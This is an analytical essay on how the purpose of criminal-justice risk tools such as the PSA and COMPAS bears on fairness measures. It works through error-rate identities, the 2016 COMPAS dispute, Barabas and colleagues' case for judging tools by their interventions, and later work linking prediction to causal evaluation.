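# How the purpose of a risk prediction tool determines which standard of fairness applies

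## Risk scores and the ways of measuring their fairness

A risk tool is a questionnaire, formula or model that estimates a person's chance of a stated outcome and informs a decision about them. In criminal justice, the outcome is usually a new arrest or a missed court date. American courts and prisons have used such tools in some form since the 1920s. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues point out in *Interventions over Predictions* (2018) that the great majority of these tools are regression models, simple formulas that weight a few recorded facts by how closely each is associated with the outcome.

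A risk score is the number or grade that a tool gives a person. It affects the person only when an institution acts on it, and that action, which can be anything from detention to a bus pass, is the intervention. Since 2016, researchers, journalists and the makers of risk tools have argued about whether the scores are fair to different racial groups, mostly by comparing error rates. A further question is whether a score used to jail people should meet the same standard of fairness as one used to give them bus passes. Stating that question clearly requires knowing how fairness is measured.

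### From a record to a decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a tool for people awaiting trial, and its workings are public. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors that carry points, including the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates. Four of the factors are used to score failure to appear in court, and seven are used to score new arrest. Both scores run from 1 to 6, with lower scores for people more likely to appear in court or avoid a new arrest. The PSA also predicts arrest for a violent offence, as a yes or no.

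In Calaveras County, California, the Superior Court and Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* converts risk scores into release conditions. Suppose an arrested person scores 4 for failure to appear and 5 for new arrest. The matrix equates the 4 with a 73% chance of appearing in court and the 5 with a 55% chance of avoiding a new arrest. Together, the scores lead to release Level 2, which consists of court date reminders, phone check-ins and any case-specific conditions. With the same failure-to-appear score, a new-arrest score of 4 would lead to Level 1, which has no check-ins, and a 6 would lead to Level 3, which adds a monthly office visit.

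The lines between those cells are thresholds. Flagging a person means placing them in the group selected for action, usually because their score passes a threshold. Somebody has to choose the threshold with the action in mind, since the formula does not supply it.

A judge then decides, and may depart from the grid. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Promoting Success* adds that the PSA itself recommends neither release nor detention, and that a local grid should never include detention. Some months later, the records show whether the person came to court and whether police made a new arrest, and researchers check the score against these outcomes. An arrest is not the same as a crime, since it depends partly on where police patrol and whom they stop, but the measures below all use arrest records without correcting for this.

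Risk scores are also used in decisions other than bail. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a US Justice Department guide, lists six decision points. Before trial, the tools inform decisions about release or detention and the level of supervision. In jails and prisons, they inform the choice of programmes for each person. Parole boards use them when deciding on release, and parole and probation officers use them when choosing programmes and setting the level of supervision. The list omits sentencing, but statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia allow judges to use a risk tool if the sentence stays within the guidelines, as Chouldechova notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017).

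### Error rates and parities

In an invented example, police rearrest 500 of the 1,000 people in Group A and 200 of the 1,000 people in Group B. A risk tool flags 450 people in Group A, 300 of them correctly, and 150 in Group B, 100 of them correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 150 | 50 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 200 | 100 |
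| Not flagged, not rearrested | 350 | 750 |
| Base rate (rearrested, out of everyone) | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate (flagged, out of those not rearrested) | 150/500 = 30% | 50/800 = 6.25% |
| False negative rate (not flagged, out of those rearrested) | 200/500 = 40% | 100/200 = 50% |
| False discovery rate (not rearrested, out of those flagged) | 150/450 = 33% | 50/150 = 33% |
| False omission rate (rearrested, out of those not flagged) | 200/550 = 36% | 100/850 = 12% |
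| Share flagged | 45% | 15% |

False positive and false negative rates measure errors among people grouped by whether they were later arrested, which nobody knows on the day of the decision. False discovery and false omission rates measure errors among people grouped by whether they were flagged, which the official does know. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, call these last two "conditional use" errors for that reason. Here, people who will stay free of arrest have a 30% chance of being flagged in Group A and about a 6% chance in Group B. An official who looks only at the flagged people sees no difference between the groups, because a third of the flags are wrong in each.

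The names are easy to confuse. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have the trait, which is the false discovery rate. Under that definition, the nearly fivefold gap in false positive rates in the table would disappear.

Most proposed measures of fairness require some row of the table to be equal across groups. Predictive parity requires equal precision, which is the share of flags that turn out right. Precision is 67% in both groups, so the tool passes. It fails error rate balance, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. It also fails statistical parity, which requires flagging the same share of people in every group, because it flags 45% of one group and 15% of the other. Few people defend statistical parity for predictions of crime. Chouldechova thinks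 it better suited to hiring and admissions, and Berk and colleagues object that to release equal proportions of men and women, a court might have to lock up women who endanger nobody. Overall accuracy (65% in Group A, 85% in Group B) is also a poor guide, because it counts a wrongly flagged person and a missed rearrest as equally bad.

Calibration applies to the scores on which the flag is based. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold, though writers often confuse the two standards. Suppose the flag covers two scores, and in both groups 60% of people with the lower score and 80% of people with the higher score have a new arrest. If one group's flagged people are split evenly between the two scores, precision in that group is 70%. If 90% of the other group's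 flagged people have the lower score, precision in that group is 62%, so its flagged members are less likely to have a new arrest.

A tool that ranks people well may still be poorly calibrated. The federal prison system uses a tool called PATTERN, which Congress required in the First Step Act of 2018. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025), in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, found it highly predictive. But the National Institute of Justice, in its *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), found that PATTERN overpredicts general recidivism for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people.

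The same score can also correspond to different risks in different places. In Calaveras County, California, a PSA new-arrest score of 6 corresponds to a 47% chance of staying free of arrest. In Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*, the same score corresponds to a 70% chance. An official who applied the California figure in Missouri would overstate the risk of arrest by 23 percentage points. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment* found in 2017 that 58% of the tools states had bought lacked validation on the local population. California now requires its pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*.

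### Why the measures conflict

The tool in the table has equal precision and unequal error rates, and no cleverer design would have made all of them equal. An identity in Chouldechova shows why. Write p for the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are (1 − FNR) × pN correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The number of wrong flags is also, by definition, FPR × (1 − p)N. Setting the two counts of wrong flags equal and dividing by (1 − p)N gives:

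FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For Group A this is 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. For Group B it is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625.

The factor for precision is 0.5 in both groups. The odds of rearrest, p/(1 − p), are four times as high in Group A, and the tool's designer cannot change them, so something else in the equation must differ between the groups. If precision stays at 67% and the false positive rates are to match, the tool must flag four times as large a share of rearrested people in Group B as in Group A. If Group B instead gets Group A's error rates of 30% and 40%, the tool flags 240 people wrongly and 120 correctly, and precision in Group B drops to a third. A useful tool can match both precision and error rates across these groups only if its flags are never wrong.

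Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result about the scores themselves, with no threshold involved. They set out three conditions:

- Within each group, the score equals the frequency of the outcome, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have it. (This is stricter than calibration as defined above, which requires only that the groups match each other.)
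- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

Algebra shows why calibration conflicts with giving both groups the same average scores for people with the same outcome. Let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of people who do not, with both values the same across groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). This gives y = 1 − x for Group A, where p = 0.5, and y = (1 − x)/4 for Group B, where p = 0.2. Both equations hold only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and the conflict disappears,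 but the solution that always exists gives everybody the same score, which is useless.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The result applies to a judge's private estimates as well as to a formula's scores, because it does not depend on who or what produces them.

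How much the theorem proves about fairness is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Green and Hu's objection that calling a clash of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The objection seems right as far as it goes, since the theorem rules out a combination of equalities but doesn't show that fairness requires any of them.

### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

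These theorems arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores people from 1 to 10. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, matched them to later arrests, and counted every score of 5 or more as higher risk. They calculated error rates for 7,214 people. Among those who were not arrested again within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher-risk score. Among those who were arrested again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

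Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica* by appealing to another measure in the table, predictive parity. ProPublica's own counts roughly support the company's claim. Of the defendants rated higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest. In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp added evidence of calibration in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Among people with low scores, police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants; for medium scores the figures were 53% and 56%, and for high scores 73% and 75%.

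Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova traced the gap in error rates to the difference in base rates in the Broward data, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because precision was about equal for the two groups, the identity means their error rates had to differ. A stricter threshold did not remove the gap. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

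Neither ProPublica nor its critics started from the purpose of the score. ProPublica limited its sample to people awaiting trial, on the ground that Broward County mainly used the scores to decide whom to release. But it took its threshold from a remark in Northpointe's guide about which scores interest supervision agencies, which is a different use. Flores and colleagues came closer. They objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people under supervision after their cases had ended, and they urged anyone examining a tool to start from a solid understanding of its purpose. However, they used this point to criticize ProPublica's sample and did not ask whether a score for supervising people should meet a different standard of fairness from a score for jailing them.

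### Outcomes with and without the intervention

All of these measures compare a prediction with what happened, which depends partly on what the institution did. The Calaveras defendant who answers the phone check-ins and stays out of trouble might or might not have done so without them. Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome a person would have with the intervention and Y(0) for the outcome the same person would have without it. The difference, Y(1) − Y(0), is the treatment effect, where "treatment" means any intervention, including detention. Records show only one of these potential outcomes for each person, so researchers estimate averages over people who share the same recorded characteristics, X. The untreated risk, E[Y(0) | X], is the chance of the outcome if the institution does not intervene. Suppose that of 100 similar defendants, 45 would have a new arrest without check-ins and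 38 would have one with them. Their untreated risk is 45%, and the check-ins lower it by an average of seven percentage points. Another 100 defendants might have the same untreated risk and gain nothing from check-ins. A score fitted to past arrests cannot be used to distinguish these two groups, and it may also misjudge the untreated risk, because institutions intervened with the people in the old records too.

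Chouldechova restricts her analysis of harm to cases in which a high score brings a stricter penalty. She mentions in passing that a high score on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a tool used by federal probation officers, may bring something closer to a benefit. The identity and the conflict between the measures hold in either case, which leaves open whether the use of the score can determine which measure to apply.

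## The argument of Barabas and colleagues for judging risk tools by their interventions

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about how to test a forecast for bias, but both assumed that forecasting was what a risk tool is for. In February 2018, Barabas and colleagues, five researchers at MIT and Harvard, questioned that assumption. They wanted risk tools to help officials find out what would lower a person's risk, and they thought the dispute over bias had distracted people from asking for such tools. Their argument has five steps:

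1. Most risk tools inform decisions about treatment and supervision, and do not only forecast.
2. Even a bail decision is an intervention in somebody's life.
3. Institutions that use scores only to predict keep punishing the same people, and punishment can make those people more likely to offend again.
4. The statistical methods behind the tools find characteristics that go together with crime. Changing such a characteristic may not change the amount of crime.
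5. Risk tools should therefore help to diagnose the causes of crime, and researchers should test interventions with methods that measure effects.

### Four generations of risk tools

Histories of risk tools usually divide them into four generations. Barabas and colleagues retell this history to show that prediction was the overriding aim of only one generation.

The first generation of risk assessment dates from the 1920s. Skilled professionals assessed people against a standard list of topics to choose a treatment for them, and nobody checked their judgments statistically. By the 1970s, critics considered these assessments subjective and inaccurate, and many officials had come to believe that "nothing works" in rehabilitation. Developers of the second generation used regression to find the recorded facts that best predicted a new offence. These were mostly facts that nobody can change, such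 as age and criminal history, so a high score could be used to justify locking someone up but did not show what else might help.

In the 1980s, reformers who wanted fewer people in prison added "criminogenic needs" to the third generation of risk tools. These were problems that they believed contributed to offending and that a programme could address, such as unemployment or drug use. Many of them predicted reoffending less well than criminal history did, but the reformers included them because officials could act on them. The fourth generation, in the 1990s, added characteristics that affect how a person responds to treatment, including intelligence, self-esteem and psychological disorders. *The Use of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* (Van Ginneken, 2019) describes a broader trend from a welfare-oriented approach to a neoliberal one in which clinical experts have a smaller role. The return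 to treatment partly went against this trend.

The last two generations of risk tools follow the risk-needs-responsivity framework. Officials who use it reserve the most intensive programmes for people at higher risk, aim them at needs linked to offending, and adapt the delivery to the person. A guide for professionals, *Fetal alcohol spectrum disorder and Risk-Need-Responsivity Model*, lists criminal history, family relationships, and school and work among the areas to assess. It also lists "pro-criminal attitudes", such as the excuse that "everybody in this neighborhood carries a gun".

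Barabas and colleagues borrow a distinction from the risk researchers John Monahan and Jennifer Skeem. Prediction-oriented assessment aims to forecast reoffending accurately and efficiently, while reduction-oriented assessment informs plans for treatment and supervision.

Barabas and colleagues are more certain than their evidence allows about how many tools serve the second aim. They say that most tools now in use rest on the risk-needs-responsivity framework, but they give no count, and the article they cite is from 2005. The PSA, the pretrial tool described earlier, does not fit that framework because none of its nine factors is a need that a programme could address. Officials still use it to choose interventions, such as the phone check-ins in Calaveras County. More generally, the Council of State Governments Justice Center (2013) describes risk tools as support for decisions about services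 and supervision, from intake to the closing of a case.

A critic could accept all this and conclude that forecasting and treatment planning need separate tools. Skeem and Monahan's review *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* describes a debate over that separation. If officials did keep the two apart, a pure forecasting tool would still be appropriate for decisions that require only a forecast, and bail is the usual example.

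### Bail, umbrellas and rain dances

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) made the case for forecasting by comparing two decisions about rain. An official facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and so needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Another official sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. This official needs only the chance of rain, because it is already known that an umbrella keeps rain off.

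Write X₀ for the decision, Y for the outcome (rain) and π for the payoff, which depends on both. A change in the decision changes the payoff in two ways:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct effect of the decision on the payoff. Its size depends on Y, since an umbrella is worth more in heavier rain, so the official has to predict Y. The second term is the effect that runs through the outcome, and it contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the decision on the outcome, which takes causal research to estimate. This term is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, so a forecast is enough. A rain dance is useful only if it brings rain, so its first term is zero and its payoff depends on the causal effect.

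Their main example is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and its benefits take months to appear, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They used insurance records to predict which patients would die within a year. They estimated that giving the operations to other eligible people instead of the riskiest 10% would avert 10,512 futile operations, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

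They also named bail as a prediction problem, and Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied that example using the records of 758,027 people whom police arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a machine learning model to predict whether each defendant would miss a court date if released. The paper calls this outcome "crime" because state law told bail judges to consider only the risk of flight. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed a court date. In a simulation, jailing people in order of predicted risk cut missed court dates by up to 24.8% without changing the jailing rate, or cut the jail population by 42.0% with no more missed court dates. Either gain was possible with a smaller share of Black and Hispanic people in jail.

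Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the simulation estimated this from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. The researchers also made a comparison that doesn't require such a guess. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges had a jailing rate 13.0 percentage points higher and reduced crime by 18.7%. If they had chosen the extra defendants in order of predicted risk, an increase of 6.3 points would have achieved the same reduction.

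Barabas and colleagues object to treating the decision as a forecast, though they do not dispute these figures. A judge sets conditions as well as choosing between jail and release. Cash bail, which supporters of the new tools want to eliminate, is itself an intervention. Barabas and colleagues call it ineffective, citing a study by Gupta, Hansman and Frenchman that linked high bail to more long-term reoffending. For them, the useful question is whether a tool helps judges decide whom to release and on what conditions.

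Who is right depends on the judge's options and on how long outcomes are counted. Suppose the judge can only jail or release people, and only missed court dates before trial matter. Jail prevents those missed dates whoever the person is, so the judge needs only a forecast of behaviour on release. Phone check-ins are different, because the judge also needs to know whether they improve attendance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about supervised release, which can mean anything from electronic monitoring to help from a counsellor. Courts use the same scores for detention and for supervised release, although detention prevents offences in the community and the effect of supervision is unclear.

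Once crimes committed after the case ends are counted, jail is no longer just a response to a predicted risk, because time in jail may change how likely those crimes are. So Barabas and colleagues are right about bail as courts usually practise it. The bail study answers the narrower question of whom a court should jail if it is going to jail somebody.

### Punishment as a cause of later crime

Barabas and colleagues' moral objection to tools that only predict is that using them can contribute to later crimes. A tool that relies on criminal history gives higher scores to people whom police and courts have already dealt with. Higher scores lead to more detention, which weakens family ties and makes work harder to find. This can lead to new offences, and the longer record then raises the next score. Critics of prediction call this a "ratchet effect" on the groups that police watch most closely.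 Barabas and colleagues describe the harm as "iatrogenic", a medical word for illness caused by treatment.

Barabas and colleagues have better evidence for the harm that detention does than for the role of prediction. On detention, they can cite studies designed to measure effects. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, for example, found that pretrial detention weakens a defendant's position in plea bargaining and that a conviction reduces later employment in the formal labour market. On prediction, Barabas and colleagues observe that the move to standardized decisions since the 1970s "accompanied" a sharp rise in imprisonment. This is a correlation, and they themselves warn against acting on correlations.

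Defenders of prediction can answer that jail causes the harm, and that better forecasts make it possible to jail fewer people. Their best evidence is the 42.0% figure from the bail study. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, later calculated the social return on algorithms in four fields, including criminal justice, and concluded that each offered large benefits as a "free lunch". They took this as a reason for more research and careful evaluation, not necessarily for wider use.

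But a forecast lowers the jail population only if officials use it for that purpose. The 42.0% figure assumes that judges follow the ranking and accept the old number of missed court dates. They could equally follow the ranking, jail as many people as before, and have fewer missed court dates instead. The simulation also leaves out everything that happens after the case ends, so it cannot show whether the cycle would end. Both sides agree that jail does harm, and Kleinberg and colleagues cite the same work by Dobbie and co-authors when they list the harms.

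Sonja Starr, a law professor, had raised a related objection in 2014 in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*. She pointed out that risk tools forecast whether a person will reoffend, not how a prison sentence would change that. Suppose that of 100 people like Ann, 60 would reoffend after probation and 65 after prison. Of 100 people like Bea, 40 would reoffend after probation and 30 after prison. Ann would correctly get the higher risk score. But a judge who therefore sends Ann to prison and gives Bea probation prevents less crime after release than one who does the reverse, although prison does keep Ann out of the community for a while. Starr's point anticipates part of the argument Barabas and colleagues make, but they cite her article in a list of works on bias, not for this point.

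### Correlates and causes

The items on the questionnaire have a similar problem, because regression weights them only by their association with the outcome. Researchers who study violence accept this. *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* defines a risk factor as a correlate that comes before the outcome, without implying that it causes it. This leads to problems when officials treat risk factors as things to fix.

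Barabas and colleagues take their central example from Prins and Reich's *Can we avoid reductionism in risk reduction?* (2018). In the example, intensive policing leads to more rearrests and also makes people resent the police. An assessor records the resentment as "antisocial cognition". The resentment then predicts rearrest without causing it.

For example, suppose that of 1,000 people on probation, 500 live where policing is heavy and 500 where it is light. Police rearrest 60% of the people in the heavily policed area and 20% in the other. Within each area, resentment makes no difference to the rearrest rate, but it is much more common where policing is heavy.

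| | Resentful | Not resentful |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy policing | 240 of 400 rearrested (60%) | 60 of 100 rearrested (60%) |
| Light policing | 20 of 100 rearrested (20%) | 80 of 400 rearrested (20%) |
| Everyone | 260 of 500 rearrested (52%) | 140 of 500 rearrested (28%) |

A developer who saw only the bottom row would count resentment as a strong risk factor, because resentful people are almost twice as likely to have a new arrest. Yet a course that cured everyone's resentment would leave 400 people rearrested, exactly as before. Policing the first area as lightly as the second would reduce the total to 200. (That is a fall in arrests, and not necessarily in crime.)

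Researchers disagree about whether real attitudes have as little effect on crime as the ones in this example. Banse (2013), in *Pro-Criminal Attitudes, Intervention, and Recidivism*, reports that meta-analyses consistently link pro-criminal attitudes to reoffending, with small to moderate effects. Banse also cites Sykes and Matza's theory that people have to find an excuse before they can bring themselves to break the law. If that is right, a course that undermines the excuses should prevent crimes. Karp (2023), in the *Stanford Law Review*, argues that nobody has shown the attitude items to be causal, that their correlation with reoffending is weak, and that including them has made tools predict less well. Prins and Reich's example cannot settle the dispute, because attitudes would correlate with reoffending under either view, but it does show that the correlation is no reason to expect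 the course to work.

The table also shows a weakness in the contrast Barabas and colleagues draw between regression and machine learning, as ways to find correlates, and causal inference, as a way to find causes. Within each of the first two rows, resentment and rearrest are not linked, and an analyst who recorded the intensity of policing and added it to the regression would see that.

Researchers routinely use regression to estimate causal effects. In regression adjustment, which Liu and colleagues describe, a researcher fits one model to people who received an intervention and another to people who did not, predicts everyone's outcome with and without the intervention, and averages the difference. Economists also use machine learning for causal questions, as Kleinberg and colleagues mention in the bail study. Barabas and colleagues themselves give a study of electronic monitoring in Florida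 as an example of causal inference, and that study matched defendants on propensity scores, which researchers usually estimate by regression.

Barabas and colleagues could concede this without weakening their argument much. Whether an estimate is causal depends on the design of the study. Either chance must decide who gets the intervention, or the researcher must have good reason to think that the records include everything that influenced both the intervention and the outcome. Developers of risk tools, by contrast, usually keep a variable if it improves the forecast, as resentment does in the table. Barabas and colleagues are mainly criticizing this way of choosing variables.

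Choosing variables like this also hides any cause that everyone in the data shares. If nearly everyone the police arrest is poor, poverty cannot help predict which of them will be arrested again, so it gets no weight in the formula, even if ending poverty would prevent many of the crimes. Prins and Reich describe this mistake as confusing the causes of crime with the causes of individual differences in crime. According to Barabas and colleagues, influential developers of risk tools have made this mistake by dismissing as a myth the idea that crime is rooted in "structured inequality".

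Risk tools can also miss causes that matter mainly for a minority. Analyses of the LSI-R, a common tool, found that its variables reflect men's offending and omit well-established routes into crime for women, such as childhood sexual abuse. *Cumulative Risk as a Marker of Social Context* reports that, in research on young people and adults with several risk factors, the number of factors seems to matter more than which ones they are. That is hard to explain if each factor is a separate cause that needs its own treatment.

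### Diagnosis and trials

Barabas and colleagues conclude that a risk tool should be a diagnostic instrument, and that machine learning should be a source of ideas for causal research. Researchers might find from a model that some characteristic predicts reoffending unusually well. They would then test whether changing it reduces reoffending, preferably in a randomised trial. Because the intervention is assigned at random, the two groups in a trial are alike on average, and a difference in their outcomes measures the effect. Researchers can also use trials to answer practical questions that they can't answer with a forecast, such as when in a sentence to begin behavioural therapy and how many hours to give.

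*Interrelatedness of Family and Parenting Risk Factors for Juvenile Delinquency* describes a meta-analysis of programmes for the families of young offenders, in which the apparent benefits shrank as the quality of the evaluations rose and vanished under the strictest methods. This is a good argument for trials, but it is also a problem for the "interventions over predictions" approach, because a tool that matches people to interventions is only as useful as the interventions. Liu and colleagues remark that researchers in social fields often find effects close to zero. The risk-needs-responsivity framework gives limited help here because it identifies what to change in a person but, as *Agency, Criminogenic Risk and Needs, and Recidivism* points out, does not explain how people change.

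Trials are also uncommon in criminal justice. A large survey that Barabas and colleagues cite found that only 16% of US evaluations used a randomised experiment. Prisons lack the resources for them, and some researchers have ethical doubts about putting vulnerable people in a control group. Barabas and colleagues reply that medicine faces the same difficulties, often with lives at stake, and has established ways to handle them. Medicine and law both ran their first randomised trials in the early 1930s. US regulators now require evidence from trials before they approve a new drug, and ethics boards oversee experiments on patients. Lawyers, however, have mostly resisted testing what courts do. Barabas and colleagues cite the legal scholar James Greiner, who blames a lack of political will.

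The comparison with medicine works well for supportive interventions. If a court can afford therapy for only half of the people who want it, a lottery is a defensible way to choose, and the people who lose are no worse off than if the programme did not exist. The comparison works badly for jail. A patient agrees to join a drug trial, may leave it, and takes the drug in the hope of getting better, none of which would be true of a defendant jailed by lottery.

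Where a trial is impossible or too risky, Barabas and colleagues recommend causal studies of existing records. Some of these are persuasive because courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and Gupta and co-authors used this to study the effects of high bail. Studies that match similar people after the fact rely on the stronger assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumption may fail if the judge reacted to a defendant's demeanour, which researchers cannot see in the data.

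Even a perfect trial measures an average effect. If a trial finds the same rearrest rate with and without supervision, supervision might make no difference to anyone. Or it might prevent the rearrest of 20 people in every hundred while causing the rearrest of 20 others, perhaps because officers watch them more closely. Separate estimates for groups of people with the same recorded characteristics are still averages within each group.

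For this reason, the word "diagnostic" is too strong. A doctor who diagnoses an infection has found something in that patient, whereas a causal study of young men with drug convictions shows what tends to help such men, and the defendant may be an exception. Barabas and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they recommend ethnographic research to get beyond average effects. Risk scores are also averages over similar people, so this limit is no reason to prefer forecasting.

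### Where this leaves the fairness measures

Barabas and colleagues describe the dispute over measures of fairness in order to set it aside. They argue that people have weighed trade-offs between the measures when they should have been asking what the tools are for. They do not say which measure suits which purpose, for instance that a tool used for detention should have equal false positive rates, or that a tool used for housing help should have equal false negative rates. Other writers matched measures to purposes. Barabas and colleagues also use the terms loosely, attributing the demand for "predictive parity" to critics of the tools, although Northpointe relied on that measure to defend COMPAS.

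It is not entirely clear how far Barabas and colleagues meant to dismiss the measures. In one version of their abstract, they write that the core ethical debate is "not simply one of bias or accuracy", but they omit "simply" in the conference proceedings.

The milder wording is easier to defend. Suppose a court stops using a tool to jail people and starts using it to choose their therapy. If its developers studied mostly men, the tool may direct women to programmes that do not help them. Barabas and colleagues themselves make a similar complaint about the LSI-R. The new purpose is better, but the tool may still be unfair, and comparing false positive rates might not reveal the unfairness.

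### The "Bridging" papers

The fullest development of the argument since then is a 2025 paper led by Lydia Liu, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Angela Zhou, with more than thirty authors from computer science, statistics, law and the social sciences. Liu and colleagues argue that an institution changes its policy when it adopts a risk tool, so people should judge the tool by its effects, as they would any other policy. They credit Barabas and colleagues with the argument that predicting crime neither reduces it nor reveals its root causes, and they extend that argument to hospitals, schools and welfare offices.

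Barabas and colleagues still see a place for forecasting. They accept the umbrella example but contrast it with a physician deciding whether to prescribe a drug, who needs to know what difference the drug will make. They argue that a forecast is enough when an institution already has an action that works for practically everyone at risk. Their example is a programme in Los Angeles that offers substantial cash help to people who are likely to become homeless. If the money is effective enough, the programme only has to identify those people.

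Whether an intervention helps or harms the person does not determine which kind of evidence the institution needs, although Barabas and colleagues leave the impression that prediction goes with punishment and causal research with help. The Los Angeles programme is supportive and may need only a forecast. Electronic monitoring is burdensome, and a court that wants to justify it needs to know whether it works.

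Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the thesis more compactly in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*. A risk tool can affect outcomes only by influencing decisions. Telling an official that somebody's risk is 80% improves nothing until the official acts differently. They therefore want evaluators to check separately whether the scores changed decisions and whether those changes improved outcomes. The court needs to change how it presents and uses a good score if judges ignore it, and needs a better intervention if judges follow the score but outcomes stay the same.

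One of their examples is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reported score was over 0.80 on a common measure of how well a tool ranks people, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It also raised so many false alarms that staff came to distrust it.

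Neither paper matches fairness measures to uses. Liu and colleagues refer readers elsewhere for most of that subject, and mention in a footnote the criticism that equalizing predictions across groups may do little for the benefits people get from decisions. But they insist that choosing whom to target is a moral decision. Cook County, Illinois, for a time used a grid that recommended supervised release for people whose PSA scores passed a threshold. Liu and colleagues argue that if the designers of such a grid believe people at higher risk warrant closer scrutiny, the designers should defend that belief on moral grounds and not pass it off as efficiency.

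## What the purpose of a risk tool is, and how it changes in use

Barabas and colleagues asked what risk tools are for. The question has several answers, because people use the word "purpose" for at least five things:

1. The predicted outcome is the event that the developers trained the tool to predict, such as a new arrest within two years.
2. The stated aim is what the developers or sponsors say they want to achieve, such as a smaller jail population.
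3. The intended use is the decision that a law, an agency or the vendor has approved the tool to inform.
4. The available actions are what the official who sees the score can do about it.
5. The actual use is what officials do with the score in practice.

Anyone who thinks that a risk tool's purpose determines which standard of fairness applies has to say which purpose they mean. People arguing over COMPAS did not do so. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) argues that people should first settle whether they are judging a formula or the formula together with the institution that uses it.

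### Reoffending and hospital readmission

Raji and colleagues compare a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will reoffend with one that predicts whether a discharged patient will return to hospital. Both models use the records of people who have left an institution to estimate their chance of coming back. The data and methods are so alike that a statistician could treat the two tasks as nearly the same. But the tasks mean very different things to the institutions involved, and Raji and colleagues attribute this to the people, organisations and social norms around each model.

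Much of the difference lies in what each institution can do with a score. A nurse who sees a high readmission score can phone the patient, arrange a home visit or suggest a longer stay, and the patient can usually refuse. A parole board that sees a high reoffending score can keep the person in prison. Institutions also assign blame differently. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, cuts its payments to hospitals with too many readmissions, so a patient's return counts partly as the hospital's failure, whereas a rearrest counts as the failure of the person arrested.

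Suppose a hospital's model and a parole board's model each have a false positive rate of 30%. The hospital makes unnecessary phone calls to three in ten of the patients who would have stayed well, while three in ten of the prisoners who would have stayed out of trouble may spend more months in prison. The predicted outcome therefore does not determine how serious an error rate is. It does limit what anyone can learn from the score, and a badly chosen outcome, such as medical spending used in place of illness, can make a tool unsuitable for any use.

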